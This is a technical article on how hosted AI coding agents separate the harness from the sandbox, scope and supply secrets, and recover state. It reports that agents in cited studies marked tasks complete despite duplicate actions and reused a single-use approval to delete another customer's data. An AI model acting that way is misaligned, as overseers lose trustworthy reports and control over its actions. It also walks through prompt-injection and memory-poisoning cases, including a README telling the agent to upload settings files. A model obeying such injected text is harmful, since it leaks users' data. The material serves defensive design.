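The proxy prevents a malicious library from copying the real token, but the library may still be able to send its own requests through the proxy while the session lasts. Anthropic's proxy blocks branch deletion, which would have prevented one of the accidents in the company's internal log, and it blocks pushes of anything except a branch. The repository's rules on GitHub and the access the user has connected determine which branches a session may change, so a harmful commit could still reach an unprotected branch.

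The proxy also does not protect the harness, whose files and memory are on the same machine as the code it runs. The harness still needs a connection to the model. Anthropic warns that Claude Code can reach its API even when a user has disabled network access, and that data may leave the machine this way.

Claude Code's hosted sessions avoid the worst fault of the first Managed Agents container. Luzzardi writes that when the harness runs inside the sandbox, losing the sandbox means losing the session. But when Anthropic reclaims an inactive session's virtual machine, the user can reopen the session on a new machine with the conversation restored. Shell commands that were still running are lost, so Claude has to run them again.

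Companies that host their own sessions get less protection by default. They supply their own Git credentials, are responsible for isolating the machines, and cannot use network secrets. Unless such a company builds its own proxy, the harness and the credentials may end up on one machine again.

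## Running the harness outside the execution machine

Moving the harness to a separate server takes its keys, its files and the session log off the machine where untrusted code runs. The harness and that code no longer share an operating system, so builders don't have to rely on user accounts and file permissions to keep them apart. But each of the model's actions then has to cross a network, through an interface the builders have to design.

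### Anthropic's two calls

When Anthropic split up the single container of its Managed Agents service, it gave the harness two calls for working with an execution machine. The first, `provision({resources})`, creates a machine from a standard recipe. In the billing task, the resources would include the repository. The second, `execute(name, input)`, calls the named tool with the arguments in `input` and returns a string. The search for "discount" might be `execute("bash", "grep -rn discount src/")`, which would return the matching lines.

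The harness needs very little information about the environment where its commands run, which could be a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator, to use Anthropic's examples. One harness can also use several machines, such as a Linux machine for the billing service and a Mac for the company's iPhone app. The model has to choose where to send each command, and Anthropic says it began with a single container partly because earlier models could not do this well.

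### The billing task on two machines

Suppose the company runs the billing task again, this time with the harness on its own server. Before any execution machine exists, the control plane receives the Slack message, opens a session log in a database and starts a harness process, which holds the model API key.

The harness sends the model its first prompt. If that prompt includes a summary of the repository, the summary must come from an earlier session, because this session has no clone of the code yet. The model replies with a request to search for "discount". The harness checks the request, finds that the task has no machine, and calls `provision`. A new machine starts from a snapshot and receives a clone of the billing code.

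Anthropic uses the repository's access token during this step and connects it to the clone's Git settings, so later pushes and pulls work without the agent handling the token. If builders who copy this idea save the token in the clone's settings file, any command can read it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes a safer arrangement, in which repository tokens stay in a separate vault and a proxy fetches them when needed.

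The harness now calls `execute` to run the search, adds the output to the log and sends it to the model. It then installs the libraries, which is again the first time that code written by outsiders runs. A malicious installation script can read the source code, the staging login and any other credential the builders have put on the machine. The machine doesn't hold the model key, the session log or a copy of the harness that the script could replace.

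The script can still tamper with the machine's other programs. If it replaced the test runner with one that always prints "all tests passed", the harness would log that result and the model would have no evidence that it was false. The log therefore reliably records what the machine sent back, which may differ from what happened there.

For the edit and the tests, the harness also sends each command over the network and receives the result as text. It can then open the pull request by calling the code host from its own server, with a token that was never on the execution machine. Luzzardi describes a similar layout at Mendral, where the tools and credentials are on the company's backend and only shell commands and operations on workspace files go to the sandbox.

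### When the machine dies

The loop below is a sketch of how such a harness works. The names `provision` and `execute` are Anthropic's, and the rest is simplified.

```
machine = none

repeat:
    reply = call_model(recent part of log)
    add reply to log
    if reply contains no tool call:
        stop

    if the call is not allowed:
        result = "error: not permitted"
    else:
        try:
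            if machine is none:
                machine = provision({repository, image})
            result = machine.execute(reply.name, reply.input)
        if the connection fails:
            machine = none
            result = "error: the machine was lost"

    add result to log
```

Suppose the invoice tests use up all the execution machine's memory and crash it. Rivet's *Run Your Harness Outside the Sandbox* lists this among the common ways sandboxes fail, along with runaway scripts and botched tool installations. A harness on the same machine would crash too, but here the harness runs elsewhere, so only the `execute` call fails. The harness discards its reference to the crashed machine and returns an error message to the model, as it would for any failed command. If the model calls `execute` again to rerun the tests, the harness provisions a new machine because it no longer has a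 reference to one.

The replacement is a fresh copy, so the correction to the invoice code is lost unless the builders saved the disk or the agent had already pushed it. Repeating a command can also repeat its effects. The first test run may have added rows to the staging database before the crash, and the broken connection doesn't show how far the tests had got. Builders handle a crash of the harness itself separately, by keeping the log somewhere else.

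### What code on the machine cannot reach

When the harness runs outside the execution machine, code on that machine cannot read the harness's memory, keys or log unless an interface exposes them. This is true whether the code came from the model, a library or an attacker, and even if the code becomes root. Builders who run the harness inside the machine use separate user accounts to protect it, but code running as root could bypass them.

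The "unless" matters because working systems do expose some things. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how a customer's own machines can run tool calls for Managed Agents. A worker program on the customer's side first downloads the agent's skills and the session's memory stores. If it puts them on the machine where the agent's commands run, those commands can probably read them.

A remote machine also needs a way to prove that it belongs to a session. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes an environment key for this purpose and warns that code generated by the agent can read it. The key can only connect environments, so someone who stole it could not use it to call a model or start a new session. OpenAI tells developers to keep their main application key off the machine.

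The guarantee also assumes that the harness treats the results it receives as plain data. A bug in handling a very long or malformed result could let an attacker into the harness's server, and a tool that runs commands on that server would be worse. Rivet says that nothing in its design lets the agent run code on the harness's machine, which is true as long as every tool that runs commands sends them to the sandbox.

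In the billing task, the execution machine still holds the company's source code and, unless a proxy supplies it, the staging login. An attacker who controls the machine can copy both if the network allows it. Luzzardi therefore goes too far for this task in arguing that, with credentials outside the sandbox, there is no permission model to enforce and no credential leak to contain.

### What still crosses the boundary

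The model has to read the output of its commands, so the output must leave the execution machine, and it may contain an attacker's instructions. Suppose the README of a public library says that anyone fixing a rounding error should first upload the project's settings file to a certain address. The agent opens the README, `execute` returns the text, and the harness passes it to the model. Moving the harness outside the execution machine does not make the model less likely to comply.

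Moving the harness off the execution machine changes what an attacker gains if the model follows an injected instruction. A command on the execution machine can upload only what is on that machine, which no longer includes the model key or the session log. But the model can also request tools that run on the harness's server. If one of those tools can merge pull requests, an injected instruction might get the harness to merge one using the harness's token, without the attacker ever seeing the token. Preventing this requires permission checks on the harness's side.

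Confidential data crosses the boundary too. If a test prints the staging password in an error message, the password goes into the log and on to the model provider. Source code also reaches the provider, which matters to companies that choose a split design to keep their code in their own environment. Anthropic says that with self-hosted sandboxes "the agent's code, filesystem, and network egress never leave" the customer's environment. The files do stay there, but the model can work only with text it receives, so the parts of the invoice code that it reads have to go to Anthropic. A company can therefore control where its code runs and which networks that code can use, but it doesn't get complete secrecy from the vendor.

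### Devin's rule

Cognition's *Enterprise Deployment* calls Devin's two parts the Brain, which always runs in Cognition's cloud, and the Devbox, where Devin runs code and connects to the customer's systems. When a session starts, the Devbox opens an encrypted connection to an isolated container on Cognition's side, and all later operations use that connection.

Walden Yan told Latent Space that, for security, code on the execution machine has no access to the brain, where the agent reasons. He said that whatever is on the machine determines what the user and the agent are free to do, so a company should put only the most narrowly scoped secrets there.

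The rule covers the user because people can also work on the machine. Devin gives users a code editor and a desktop view of the Devbox in their browsers. A product manager who opens the billing session could use the staging login herself, even if nobody meant to give it to her. Under Yan's rule, the company assumes she can when it decides whether to put the login on the machine.

To apply the rule, the company only has to check what the machine holds and what it can connect to, without predicting what a command will do. An engineer who wants to know how much damage the agent could do on the billing task can look at the machine and find the source code, the staging login and the package-server credential. But the rule doesn't cover actions that the brain takes through its own connections to services such as GitHub and Slack, so the company has to limit those separately.

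### Using machines a company already has

Yan's second reason for the split is that companies can reuse development machines they already run. Many engineering teams maintain remote machines with the code, compilers, test databases and internal certificates. To run a harness on one of these, the company would have to add the harness's software and secrets. If the harness runs elsewhere, the machine needs only a small program that receives commands and returns results.

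This could spare the company from rebuilding its environment in the cloud. Cognition now sells the arrangement as Outposts. It says the customer installs a worker program on a virtual machine, a container or a Mac mini on someone's desk. The worker connects outward to Cognition's cloud, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming connections. The worker then takes a session from a queue and runs the session's tool calls locally. Devin still plans and calls the model from Cognition's cloud.

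Yan's rule also shows why this is dangerous. A machine that engineers have used for years may contain personal access tokens, saved passwords and a login for the live database. Once a worker runs there, the agent may be able to reach all of them. Cognition's documentation adds that anyone an outpost is shared with can run commands on its machines.

The simplest Outposts setup also reuses one machine across sessions. A malicious library installed during one task could still be there during the next, which might belong to a different person. Customers can avoid this by writing software that creates a new machine for each session and destroys it afterward. Cognition publishes a free tool that does this on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers.

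Cognition warns that Outposts shifts much of the work of isolating, monitoring and repairing machines to the customer. It recommends that security-conscious companies choose a dedicated environment that Cognition runs for them. Cognition sells that too, but the warning is reasonable because a company that reuses its machines has to clean the environment on them, even though it doesn't have to build one.

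### Faster first replies

Taking the harness out of the container also removed the wait before the first model call, which now needs only the session's log.

Anthropic measured the effect on time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of the model's response. The median fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by over 90%. Slow sessions may have improved more because they had spent most of their wait on the container, perhaps while it cloned a large repository.

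Almost all of this gain comes from sessions that don't need a machine at first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine takes 20 seconds to prepare and the model takes 2 seconds to respond. The table compares the old design with two ways of starting the machine in the new one.

| | First response | First command can run |
|---|---|---|
| Harness inside the machine | 22 seconds | 22 seconds |
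| Harness outside, machine created on request | 2 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Harness outside, machine started in parallel | 2 seconds | 20 seconds |

A session that only answers a question in the chat never runs a command, so it finishes 20 seconds sooner. The billing task also produces its first response 20 seconds sooner, but that response is a request to search the code, and the search has to wait for the machine, so the engineer gets her pull request at most 2 seconds earlier. If the harness needed a file from the repository to write its first prompt, even the first response would be no faster.

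Anthropic has described both ways of starting the machine. Its engineering article says the harness creates a container only when a tool call needs one. The later article says the environment starts while Claude begins to reason, and sessions that run no tools skip the container. Starting early saves time on coding tasks, but the operator may pay for machines that nobody uses.

The later article repeats the 60% and 90% figures and attributes them to Anthropic's own testing, so it is not a second measurement. Anthropic has not published the waits in seconds or the share of sessions that never used a container. If a company's agents nearly always run code, they will probably respond sooner but finish at about the same time.

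The split also makes each tool call slightly slower. Rivet puts the delay at about 10 milliseconds when the harness and the sandbox are in the same data center. A task with 200 tool calls would then take about 2 seconds longer, which hardly matters if the task takes an hour. The delay would be greater for a machine in a distant office.

The split can also save money, because the operator can suspend the machine whenever the agent isn't using it. Luzzardi says a sandbox takes seconds to start from cold, which is too slow to repeat before every command. Mendral's provider, Blaxel, can wake a suspended sandbox in 25 milliseconds, so Mendral suspends its sandboxes even while the model is generating a reply.

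### Where current systems run the harness

The makers of the main systems have published enough to show where each harness runs. *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) gives the clearest account of Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted coding agent. A worker creates a container with the code already in it and starts a program called the App Server inside. The App Server contains the agent loop, so in February 2026 Codex cloud ran its harness in the same container as the code.

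| System | Where the harness runs | Where commands run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | Cognition's cloud | Separate machine, run by Cognition or the customer | Cognition |
| Cursor cloud agents | In Temporal, outside the virtual machine | Separate virtual machine | Ma |
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic's servers by default | Separate container, or the customer's machine | Anthropic |
| Claude Code cloud sessions | On the session's virtual machine | Same virtual machine | Anthropic |
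| Codex cloud | In the task's container (February 2026) | Same container | Chen |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | In the developer's own application | A sandbox the developer chooses | OpenAI |
| OpenInspect | In the session's sandbox | Same sandbox | The project's README |

Anthropic and OpenAI each run the harness inside the execution machine in some systems and outside it in others. The three systems that keep it inside all use a harness that developers can also run on a laptop (Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode). The simplest way to offer such a program in the cloud is to put all of it on a remote machine. The choice to keep the harness inside may therefore reflect where the software came from more than a judgment that the design is safer.

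The two commercial systems in that group reduce the risk in other ways. Anthropic keeps GitHub credentials outside the virtual machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex cloud provides configured secrets only during container setup and removes them before the agent starts work. By default, the agent then has no internet access. Under these rules, Codex could install the private rounding library during setup, but the agent could not use a configured secret to log in to the staging database, so the invoice tests would fail.

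The SDK is a code library for building agents, and its row depends on how the developer uses it. OpenAI suggests starting with a sandbox that is just a temporary folder on the developer's own computer, so the harness and the commands share a machine. They separate only when the developer switches to a container or a hosted sandbox.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026), which announced the SDK's April update, has a section on separating the harness from the machine that runs commands. It gives much the same reasons as Anthropic does, including keeping credentials away from model-generated code and surviving the loss of a container. VentureBeat's article on Anthropic's self-hosted sandboxes mentions the April update, but says that Anthropic separates the agent loop from tool execution and that existing approaches, "including OpenAI's", do not. This is wrong as a general statement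 about OpenAI.

The claim does fit Codex cloud as Chen described it. VentureBeat may also have meant something narrower, since it presents the distinction as Anthropic's own and describes the loop running on the vendor's servers and the code on the customer's. The SDK didn't offer that combination, because the developer's application runs the loop. OpenAI's newer Agents API does offer it. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, OpenAI hosts the harness and the customer can supply the machine, or the agent can work without one. The hosted harness is an instance of Codex, so OpenAI has now run Codex both inside and outside the execution machine.

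Rivet says the industry is moving toward harnesses outside the sandbox for mature projects. Recent products from Anthropic and OpenAI support this, but many of the people recommending the design also sell it. Rivet sells software for running such harnesses, Anthropic charges for Managed Agents, and Luzzardi's company is built on the same design. Cognition, which sells Devin, argued in April that companies lose a year of progress for every year they spend building such infrastructure themselves (Cognition, 2026).

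The sellers have a commercial interest in the outside design, but anyone can check the basis of their security argument, which is that a program on one machine cannot read another machine's memory. Claims about reliability, speed and cost are harder to verify, because most are based on the sellers' own systems and no outsider has published a comparison of the two designs on the same tasks. Cole Murray's preference for the outside design is somewhat more credible because he built OpenInspect with the harness inside the execution machine, though he also earns money consulting on these systems.

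## Keeping a task's state when harness and machine are separate

When the harness runs on the execution machine, a copy of that machine's disk and memory contains nearly everything needed to continue the task. When the harness runs elsewhere, the task's state is split across machines. Builders have to store each part somewhere that survives a crash and make sure the parts are consistent when the task resumes.

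### Three kinds of state

According to Ma, Cursor treats the conversation, the agent loop and the machine as separate components. Suppose the billing agent has corrected the rounding code and started the invoice tests. The conversation contains the engineer's request and every model reply and tool result so far. In the agent loop, the harness has sent the test command and is waiting for the result. The machine's state includes the edited file, the installed libraries and the running tests.

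| State | Where builders usually keep it | What a failure of that store costs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An append-only log in a database or file store | The record of what the agent was asked and what it has tried. The edited files remain. |
| Place in the loop | A durable-execution service, or worked out from the log | The harness may repeat a step or skip one. |
| Files and processes | The machine's own disk and memory, sometimes with a saved copy elsewhere | Edits the agent hasn't pushed, installed software and running programs. |

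The stores can also become inconsistent. Suppose the builders save the machine's disk every ten minutes, and the machine fails nine minutes after the last save. The log records that the agent corrected the outdated test, but the restored disk still has the old version. A model that reads only the log will proceed as if the correction were there. The harness can guard against this by adding a log entry with the age of the restored copy and an instruction to check the files on disk.

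### Restarting a crashed harness

In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the event log outside the harness, so nothing inside the harness has to survive a crash. The harness calls `emitEvent(id, event)` to add each event to the log. After a crash, `wake(sessionId)` starts a new harness, which gets the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event.

If the harness's server loses power during the billing task, the execution machine keeps running, with the edited file still on its disk. The new harness can usually tell from the last event what to do next:

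| Last event in the log | Next step |
|---|---|
| The engineer's request, or the result of a tool call | Call the model |
| A model reply with no tool call | Nothing, because the turn is over |
| A tool call with no result | Unclear, because the command may or may not have run |

*L3M* (2026) describes a research harness that makes this calculation on every pass, not only after a crash. The harness works out from the log whether it still needs to call the model or send it a notice, or whether the turn has ended. It saves each decision before acting on it, and only one process writes to the log. A single-writer rule also helps in recovery, because a server that seems dead may only have lost its network connection. If the old harness and its replacement could both write to the log, they might both send the next command.

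The log also helps when nothing has crashed. The summary that the harness sends the model may omit a detail that matters later, such as the exact error from the first test run. Managed Agents keeps the original log instead of replacing it with the summary, so the harness can recover that detail by calling `getEvents()`, which fetches any stretch of the log.

### When a command ran but its result was lost

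A tool call with no recorded result is the hard case. Temporal's *Activity Definition*, part of the documentation for the system Cursor uses, describes how this happens when a worker finishes a step but crashes just before reporting it. The history doesn't show the step as complete, so Temporal runs it again. Temporal guarantees that the step will be "observed as completed exactly once", but the step may run several times.

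How much this matters depends on the command. Repeating a search or pushing the same commit again changes nothing, but rerunning a script that adds sample orders to the staging database could leave two copies of each order.

Builders can choose whether an interrupted step risks running twice or not running at all. *Idempotency and retries*, from Amazon Web Services, describes two settings. Under the default, an interrupted step runs again, which suits the search. Under the other, the system confirms that it has recorded the start of the step before running it, and after an interruption it raises an error instead of repeating the step. If automatic retries are also switched off, the step runs at most once. This is safer for a deployment to live servers, but after an interruption someone has to check whether the deployment happened.

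An idempotency key avoids the choice if the outside service supports such keys. The harness attaches a unique identifier to the request, and the service ignores any later request with the same identifier. AWS warns that the program must create the key in a recorded step. Otherwise the program will generate a new key after a crash, and the service will treat the retry as a new request.

Language models make this mistake easily, because a model restarted from an earlier point rarely writes the same request twice. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model wrote a new transfer with a new reference number, and the bank paid twice in all ten trials. It never paid twice without the restore. A harness that logs the model's reply before acting on it still has the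 original request after a crash and can resend it with the same key.

A model can also check whether a request succeeded before retrying it. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services, including one that triggers software deployments. When a request had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, because they usually checked first. When the request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and they duplicated it in 56% of cases.

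Li also proves that checking cannot solve this in general, because the agent cannot tell a request that never arrived from one that is late. To finish the task if the request never arrived, the agent must eventually resend it. If the original was only late, the service then acts twice. Waiting helps only if the agent knows how late a request can be. Offering idempotency keys on every write worked better, cutting duplicates from 28% to 4%.

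Builders can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate. In 90% of the runs with one, the agent reported the task complete. Li simulated the services and introduced the faults deliberately, so the rates don't show how often agents create duplicates in real use.

In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied naturally occurring failures, using recorded runs in which an agent's script failed after some of its changed had taken effect. They estimate that 24.6% of the agents' recoveries did harm, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries in their sample repeated an action, and the rest deleted data or made a new mistake. Most of the cases came from a simulated shopping application, and many involved older models, so the rate may not carry over to coding. But an ordinary error in the middle of a script can lead to a harmful recovery, even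 if no server crashes.

They also asked a small model to label its own operations with identifiers, and found no detectable benefit in 17 cases. The model generated a new identifier for the repeated operation. Li's stronger models attached keys in 98% of cases, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Both results are reasons to have the harness assign the key, but it can do so only for requests it sends. A shell script on the execution machine may make dozens of changes in one `execute` call, and the harness receives only the script's output.

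### Cursor's move to durable execution

In Cursor's first cloud design, a worker picked up an agent and ran its loop until the task was finished. ZenML's *Building and Operating Agentic AI Coding Products at Scale with Temporal* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cursor engineer Jeremy Stribling, adds that these workers crashed often. The system periodically saved progress to file storage, and after a crash a different worker resumed from the last save.

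Cursor realized it was rebuilding what Temporal already provided, so it moved the loop there. Temporal is a durable-execution system, which saves the result of every completed step. After a crash, another worker runs the loop's code from the beginning, but Temporal supplies the saved results for completed steps. The loop therefore quickly gets back to where it crashed, and Cursor doesn't pay for the same model calls again.

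Mendral does something similar with a service called Inngest, which saves progress after each turn of the loop. Luzzardi points out that a loop held only in a server's memory is lost the first time the company installs a new version of its software. If a single saved step includes both the model call and the command it leads to, a crash during the command repeats the model call, and the model may return a different command the second time.

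Ma reports that Cursor's early beta often ran at "one 9" of reliability (90%, or one failure in ten) and that moving to Temporal took it "past two 9s" (above 99%, or fewer than one failure in a hundred).

Cursor does not say what its figures measure. If they measure uptime, downtime fell from 2.4 hours a day to less than 15 minutes. If they measure completed tasks, about 100 in every 1,000 used to fail and now fewer than ten do. ZenML calls the newer figure an "activity success rate", and an activity in Temporal is a single step, such as one model call.

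A per-step measure would mean something very different for users. If each of a task's 200 steps succeeded 99% of the time and nothing retried the failures, only about 13% of tasks (0.99^200) would finish. With one retry per step, about 98% would finish if the second attempt were independent of the first. Failures are often not independent, since an outage at the model provider can make every retry fail for an hour. Temporal (2026) hosted the talk at its own conference, and neither company has published a comparison that outsiders could check.

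Durable execution also creates a new way for a task to fail when the harness is updated. Rerunning the code against saved results works only if the code calls the same steps in the same order. If a new version of the harness calls different steps, the task stops with an error. Cursor originally ran each agent as one endless program that could span many versions of the harness. It now uses shorter programs that end after each task. According to ZenML, Cursor also tests every proposed change against saved histories of real tasks.

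### Snapshots and suspension

Saving the conversation and the loop does not save the machine's state. A background agent may open its pull request on Friday and get its first review comment on Monday, and keeping the machine running all weekend would be expensive.

Cognition saves the whole machine. *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) describes how the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, takes a snapshot of memory, running processes and files before the machine shuts down. When a test result or a review comment arrives, the machine resumes where it stopped. Cognition reports that making this reliable across thousands of sessions took longer than any other infrastructure it had built.

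Cognition also argues that containers have no reliable way to do this, and that agents in containers therefore can't complete work with long waits. The second claim goes too far, because an agent can sometimes continue its work on a new machine. ZenML describes how Cursor deletes idle machines and, when the user writes again, builds new ones by checking out the agent's branch and reloading the conversation. This would work well for the billing task, because the agent has already pushed its fix. It would work badly for an agent that had spent an hour loading test data or had a dozen services running. Ma lists hibernating and restoring machines among the things Cursor has had to build, so Cursor apparently doesn't rely only on rebuilding them.

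A full snapshot also preserves any malicious program that was running on the machine, and restoring an old snapshot can bring back a permission the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues rewound an agent to the moment after it had received a single-use approval to delete one customer's data. In both trials, the agent then reused the approval to delete a different customer's data. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it refused every attempt to reuse one.

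Mendral's much shorter suspensions, between one command and the next, add little delay. Luzzardi puts each wake-up at 25 milliseconds, so a task that wakes its machine 300 times loses 7.5 seconds. If each command started a new machine instead, and starting one took an assumed 5 seconds, the same task would lose 25 minutes. However, suspension freezes everything on the machine, so a test suite running in the background makes no progress while the model generates its reply.

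### One file tool, two places to store files

Some files should outlast the task. If the billing agent learns that the company rounds invoice totals only once, it could save that as a memory for the next engineer who asks about invoices. Mendral treats its machines as disposable, so a memory saved on one could be lost when the machine is deleted, and no other session could read it before then.

Mendral therefore stores memories and skills in a database that the whole organization shares. The agent still has one tool each for reading, writing and editing files. When the model calls one, the harness checks the path and sends calls for `/workspace/invoice.py` to the execution machine and calls for `/memory/billing.md` to the database. Luzzardi prefers this to separate memory tools because models get worse at choosing the right tool as more are added, and because they have probably been trained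 on ordinary file tools. He bases this on experience and gives no measurements.

Shell commands bypass the routing. If the model runs `grep -r rounding /memory/`, the harness passes the whole command to the execution machine, where `/memory/` doesn't exist. The search fails, and the model may conclude that the company has no notes on rounding. Mendral instructs the model not to use shell commands on these paths and scans commands for them, but Luzzardi admits that neither measure is completely reliable. A script that assembles the path from two variables would probably get past the scan.

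Managed Agents avoids this problem by attaching the shared memory to the execution machine as a directory, which shell commands can search like any other, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*. But a malicious library might then write to a memory directly, without having to trick the model. In Mendral's design, the library would find no memories on the machine and would have to go through the harness to write one.

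Sharing also causes conflicts. Suppose two sessions read the same billing memory at the same time. One adds a line about rounding and saves the file. The other then saves its own copy, which has a new line about tax but not the one about rounding. Mendral keeps whichever version is saved last, so the line about rounding is lost. Luzzardi expects this to cause trouble eventually, but he worries that making sessions wait for each other could leave them stuck.

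Anthropic's interface lets a program check, without waiting, that a memory hasn't changed since the program read it. The program includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the version it read, with its update. If the hash doesn't match the stored version, the update fails and the program has to read the file again. This would save the line about rounding, but it wouldn't stop two sessions from recording opposite conclusions one after the other.

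### Attacks that survive the session

Memory also lets a prompt injection persist across sessions. An attacker could use a README to get the agent to remember that the company uploads its settings files to a certain address before each release. If the agent saves this, the instruction may reach a different engineer's session weeks later. Destroying the execution machine doesn't remove it, because the builders store memory elsewhere so that it outlasts the machine.

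Researchers disagree on how easily an attacker can get that far. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their own memory files with outside content, but they tried this only in an early exploration. Their main experiments began with the malicious text already in the files. The text could influence both the current session and later ones, with success rates that varied widely by model and type of attack.

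Attacks designed to get into memory have succeeded more often. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports average injection rates of 66.9% on Claude Code and 73.7% on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. A warning in the prompt substantially reduced these injections but gave little protection once an instruction was in memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 50.46% on OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes.

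Some of those attacks contain no obvious command. Dash and colleagues describe one that repeats a false claim across several documents so that the model treats the claim as important when condensing the conversation into a memory. They did not cover memories shared by several users, which Mendral uses and where a single bad entry would reach the most people.

The simplest defense is to stop the agent from writing where it doesn't need to. Anthropic warns that its memory stores are writable by default and recommends read-only access for reference material. A company could let its billing agent read the shared skills but write only to the billing project's store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that an audit log shows which session wrote each memory, and that developers can restore an earlier version. Restoring a memory doesn't undo what other sessions did after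 reading the bad version, so engineers would still have to find those sessions in the logs and check the code they produced.

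## How secrets are scoped and supplied

The billing agent needs credentials to do its job. The company can limit what each credential allows, and it can supply the credential in a way that stops code on the execution machine from copying it. These are separate decisions, and builders sometimes put a very powerful token behind a well-built proxy or leave a nearly harmless one in a plain text file.

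### Four ways to limit a credential

A scoped secret is a credential with limits on which resources it covers, which actions it permits, how long it works and whose sessions can use it.

Ellipsis' *Cloud Agents*, the documentation for a commercial coding agent, describes a token limited by both resource and action. An agent that writes documentation can read the code and documentation repositories, but its token can push only to the documentation repository. Ellipsis clones both repositories before the agent starts, using a separate credential that never enters the sandbox, so narrowing the agent's token doesn't break the clone.

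Most coding tasks need few permissions. In *Sandboxing coding agents*, the engineer micahflee gives a short list of permissions for a GitHub token, including write access to issues and pull requests and read-only access to automated test results. He has not yet needed to give an agent more.

Vendors' instructions can be looser. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* tells developers to grant the minimum permissions, but lists `repo` as the permission for cloning a private repository. On GitHub's older type of token, `repo` allows reading and writing in every repository the token's owner can access. GitHub's newer fine-grained tokens let the owner limit access to particular repositories and to reading only.

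Even a fine-grained GitHub token covers a whole repository, so the repository's branch rules or a proxy must confine the billing agent to its own branch.

A short lifetime makes a stolen token less useful, although an automated attack may need only seconds. But a token that lasts an hour will expire during a task that takes a day, so some program has to renew it using another credential. That credential lasts longer and is more valuable to a thief, so it should stay off the execution machine. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, developers using Managed Agents can store the renewal credential with Anthropic, which then replaces expired tokens.

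Limiting secrets by user means a token for the engineer who asked for the invoice fix shouldn't work in a session that somebody else started. This is often the hardest limit to apply, because many companies give their agent one shared account.

### Environment variables

The simplest way to supply a secret is to start the machine with it in an environment variable. Baponi, a small company that rents out sandboxes, puts the user's GitHub token in a variable called `GH_TOKEN` and in the machine's Git configuration, according to its *Remote Claude Code Sessions*. Git and GitHub's command-line tool then work on private repositories without further setup.

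Most developer tools already look for credentials in environment variables, so supplying secrets that way breaks very little. But an attacker who controls the machine gets the token itself. Replacing a secret is also awkward, because a running program keeps the variables it started with and may go on using the old value until it restarts.

Companies can easily put too many secrets on the machine this way. Murray told Latent Space that at many of his clients, people get the secrets for a development environment by asking a particular colleague. The quickest way to automate that is to copy the colleague's whole settings file, including logins the agent doesn't need.

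### Secrets that exist only during setup

OpenAI's Codex cloud removes configured secrets once setup is finished. Only setup scripts receive them, while ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task, according to *Cloud environments*.

If the setup script removes its secrets from the machine when it finishes, an attacker who takes over the machine later can't steal them. The agent apparently doesn't need a token for pushing, since Codex shows the user the changed lines when the agent finishes, and the user can open a pull request from there.

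But a malicious library could steal the secrets during setup, before the agent starts. If the setup script installs public libraries, their installation scripts can run while the secrets are present and the internet is accessible. Many package managers can turn off installation scripts, which blocks this attack if the libraries work without them. The libraries' code would still run later, during the tests, but the secrets would have been removed by then.

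A setup script can also leave a secret on the machine. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes a script that writes a GitHub token into Git's settings so that the machine can download private dependencies. Codex removes the original secret before the agent starts, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it also cleans up files the script has changed, so the agent could still read the token from Git's settings.

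That token might also spread to other tasks, because Codex saves the state of the prepared container for up to 12 hours. On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the environment shares the saved copy, so one engineer's token could end up in a colleague's session. To prevent this, the script should delete the setting before it finishes.

Setup-only secrets don't work for a program that needs a key while it runs, as the invoice tests do. In another forum thread, *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a user describes a Python program that calls several language models and needs their keys as long as the container is running. Codex users can store these keys as ordinary environment variables, but then the agent can read them.

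### A token attached to the repository

Git stores the address it pushes to in a setting called a remote. Builders can attach a credential to the remote, so `git push` works without the agent handling a token.

Anthropic says that Managed Agents wires the repository's token into the local Git remote. If that stored the token in the clone's settings file, any program on the machine could read it, which would contradict Anthropic's stated aim of making tokens unreachable from the sandbox.

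According to Anthropic's current instructions for GitHub, the token is for cloning and pushing, the API never returns it, and developers can replace it during a session. The instructions don't cover whether code in the sandbox can read the token.

A more detailed developer guide, *Managed Agents*, states that the token is never in the container and that code there cannot read it. A proxy on Anthropic's side adds the token to Git's requests after they leave the container. The guide appears to be Anthropic's own, but the copy cited here comes from a third party and dates from the time of Claude Opus 4.7. If it is still accurate, code in the container can push with the token but not read it.

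An attached repository token covers only Git operations, which do not include opening a pull request. In Managed Agents, opening one requires GitHub's MCP server, which uses a separate credential. If that credential is broad, narrowly scoping the repository token does little to limit the agent.

### One push through Claude Code's proxy

Anthropic has published more about the Git proxy for Claude Code's hosted cloud sessions. If the billing agent ran there, its push would go through these steps:

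1. Git on the virtual machine sends the push to Anthropic's proxy and presents a short-lived credential that is valid only for this session.
2. The proxy verifies the credential and examines the request. It rejects an attempt to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch.
3. The proxy adds the real GitHub credential, which never leaves Anthropic's side of the connection except to go to GitHub.
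4. The proxy forwards the push to GitHub, which applies the repository's branch rules and accepts or rejects it.

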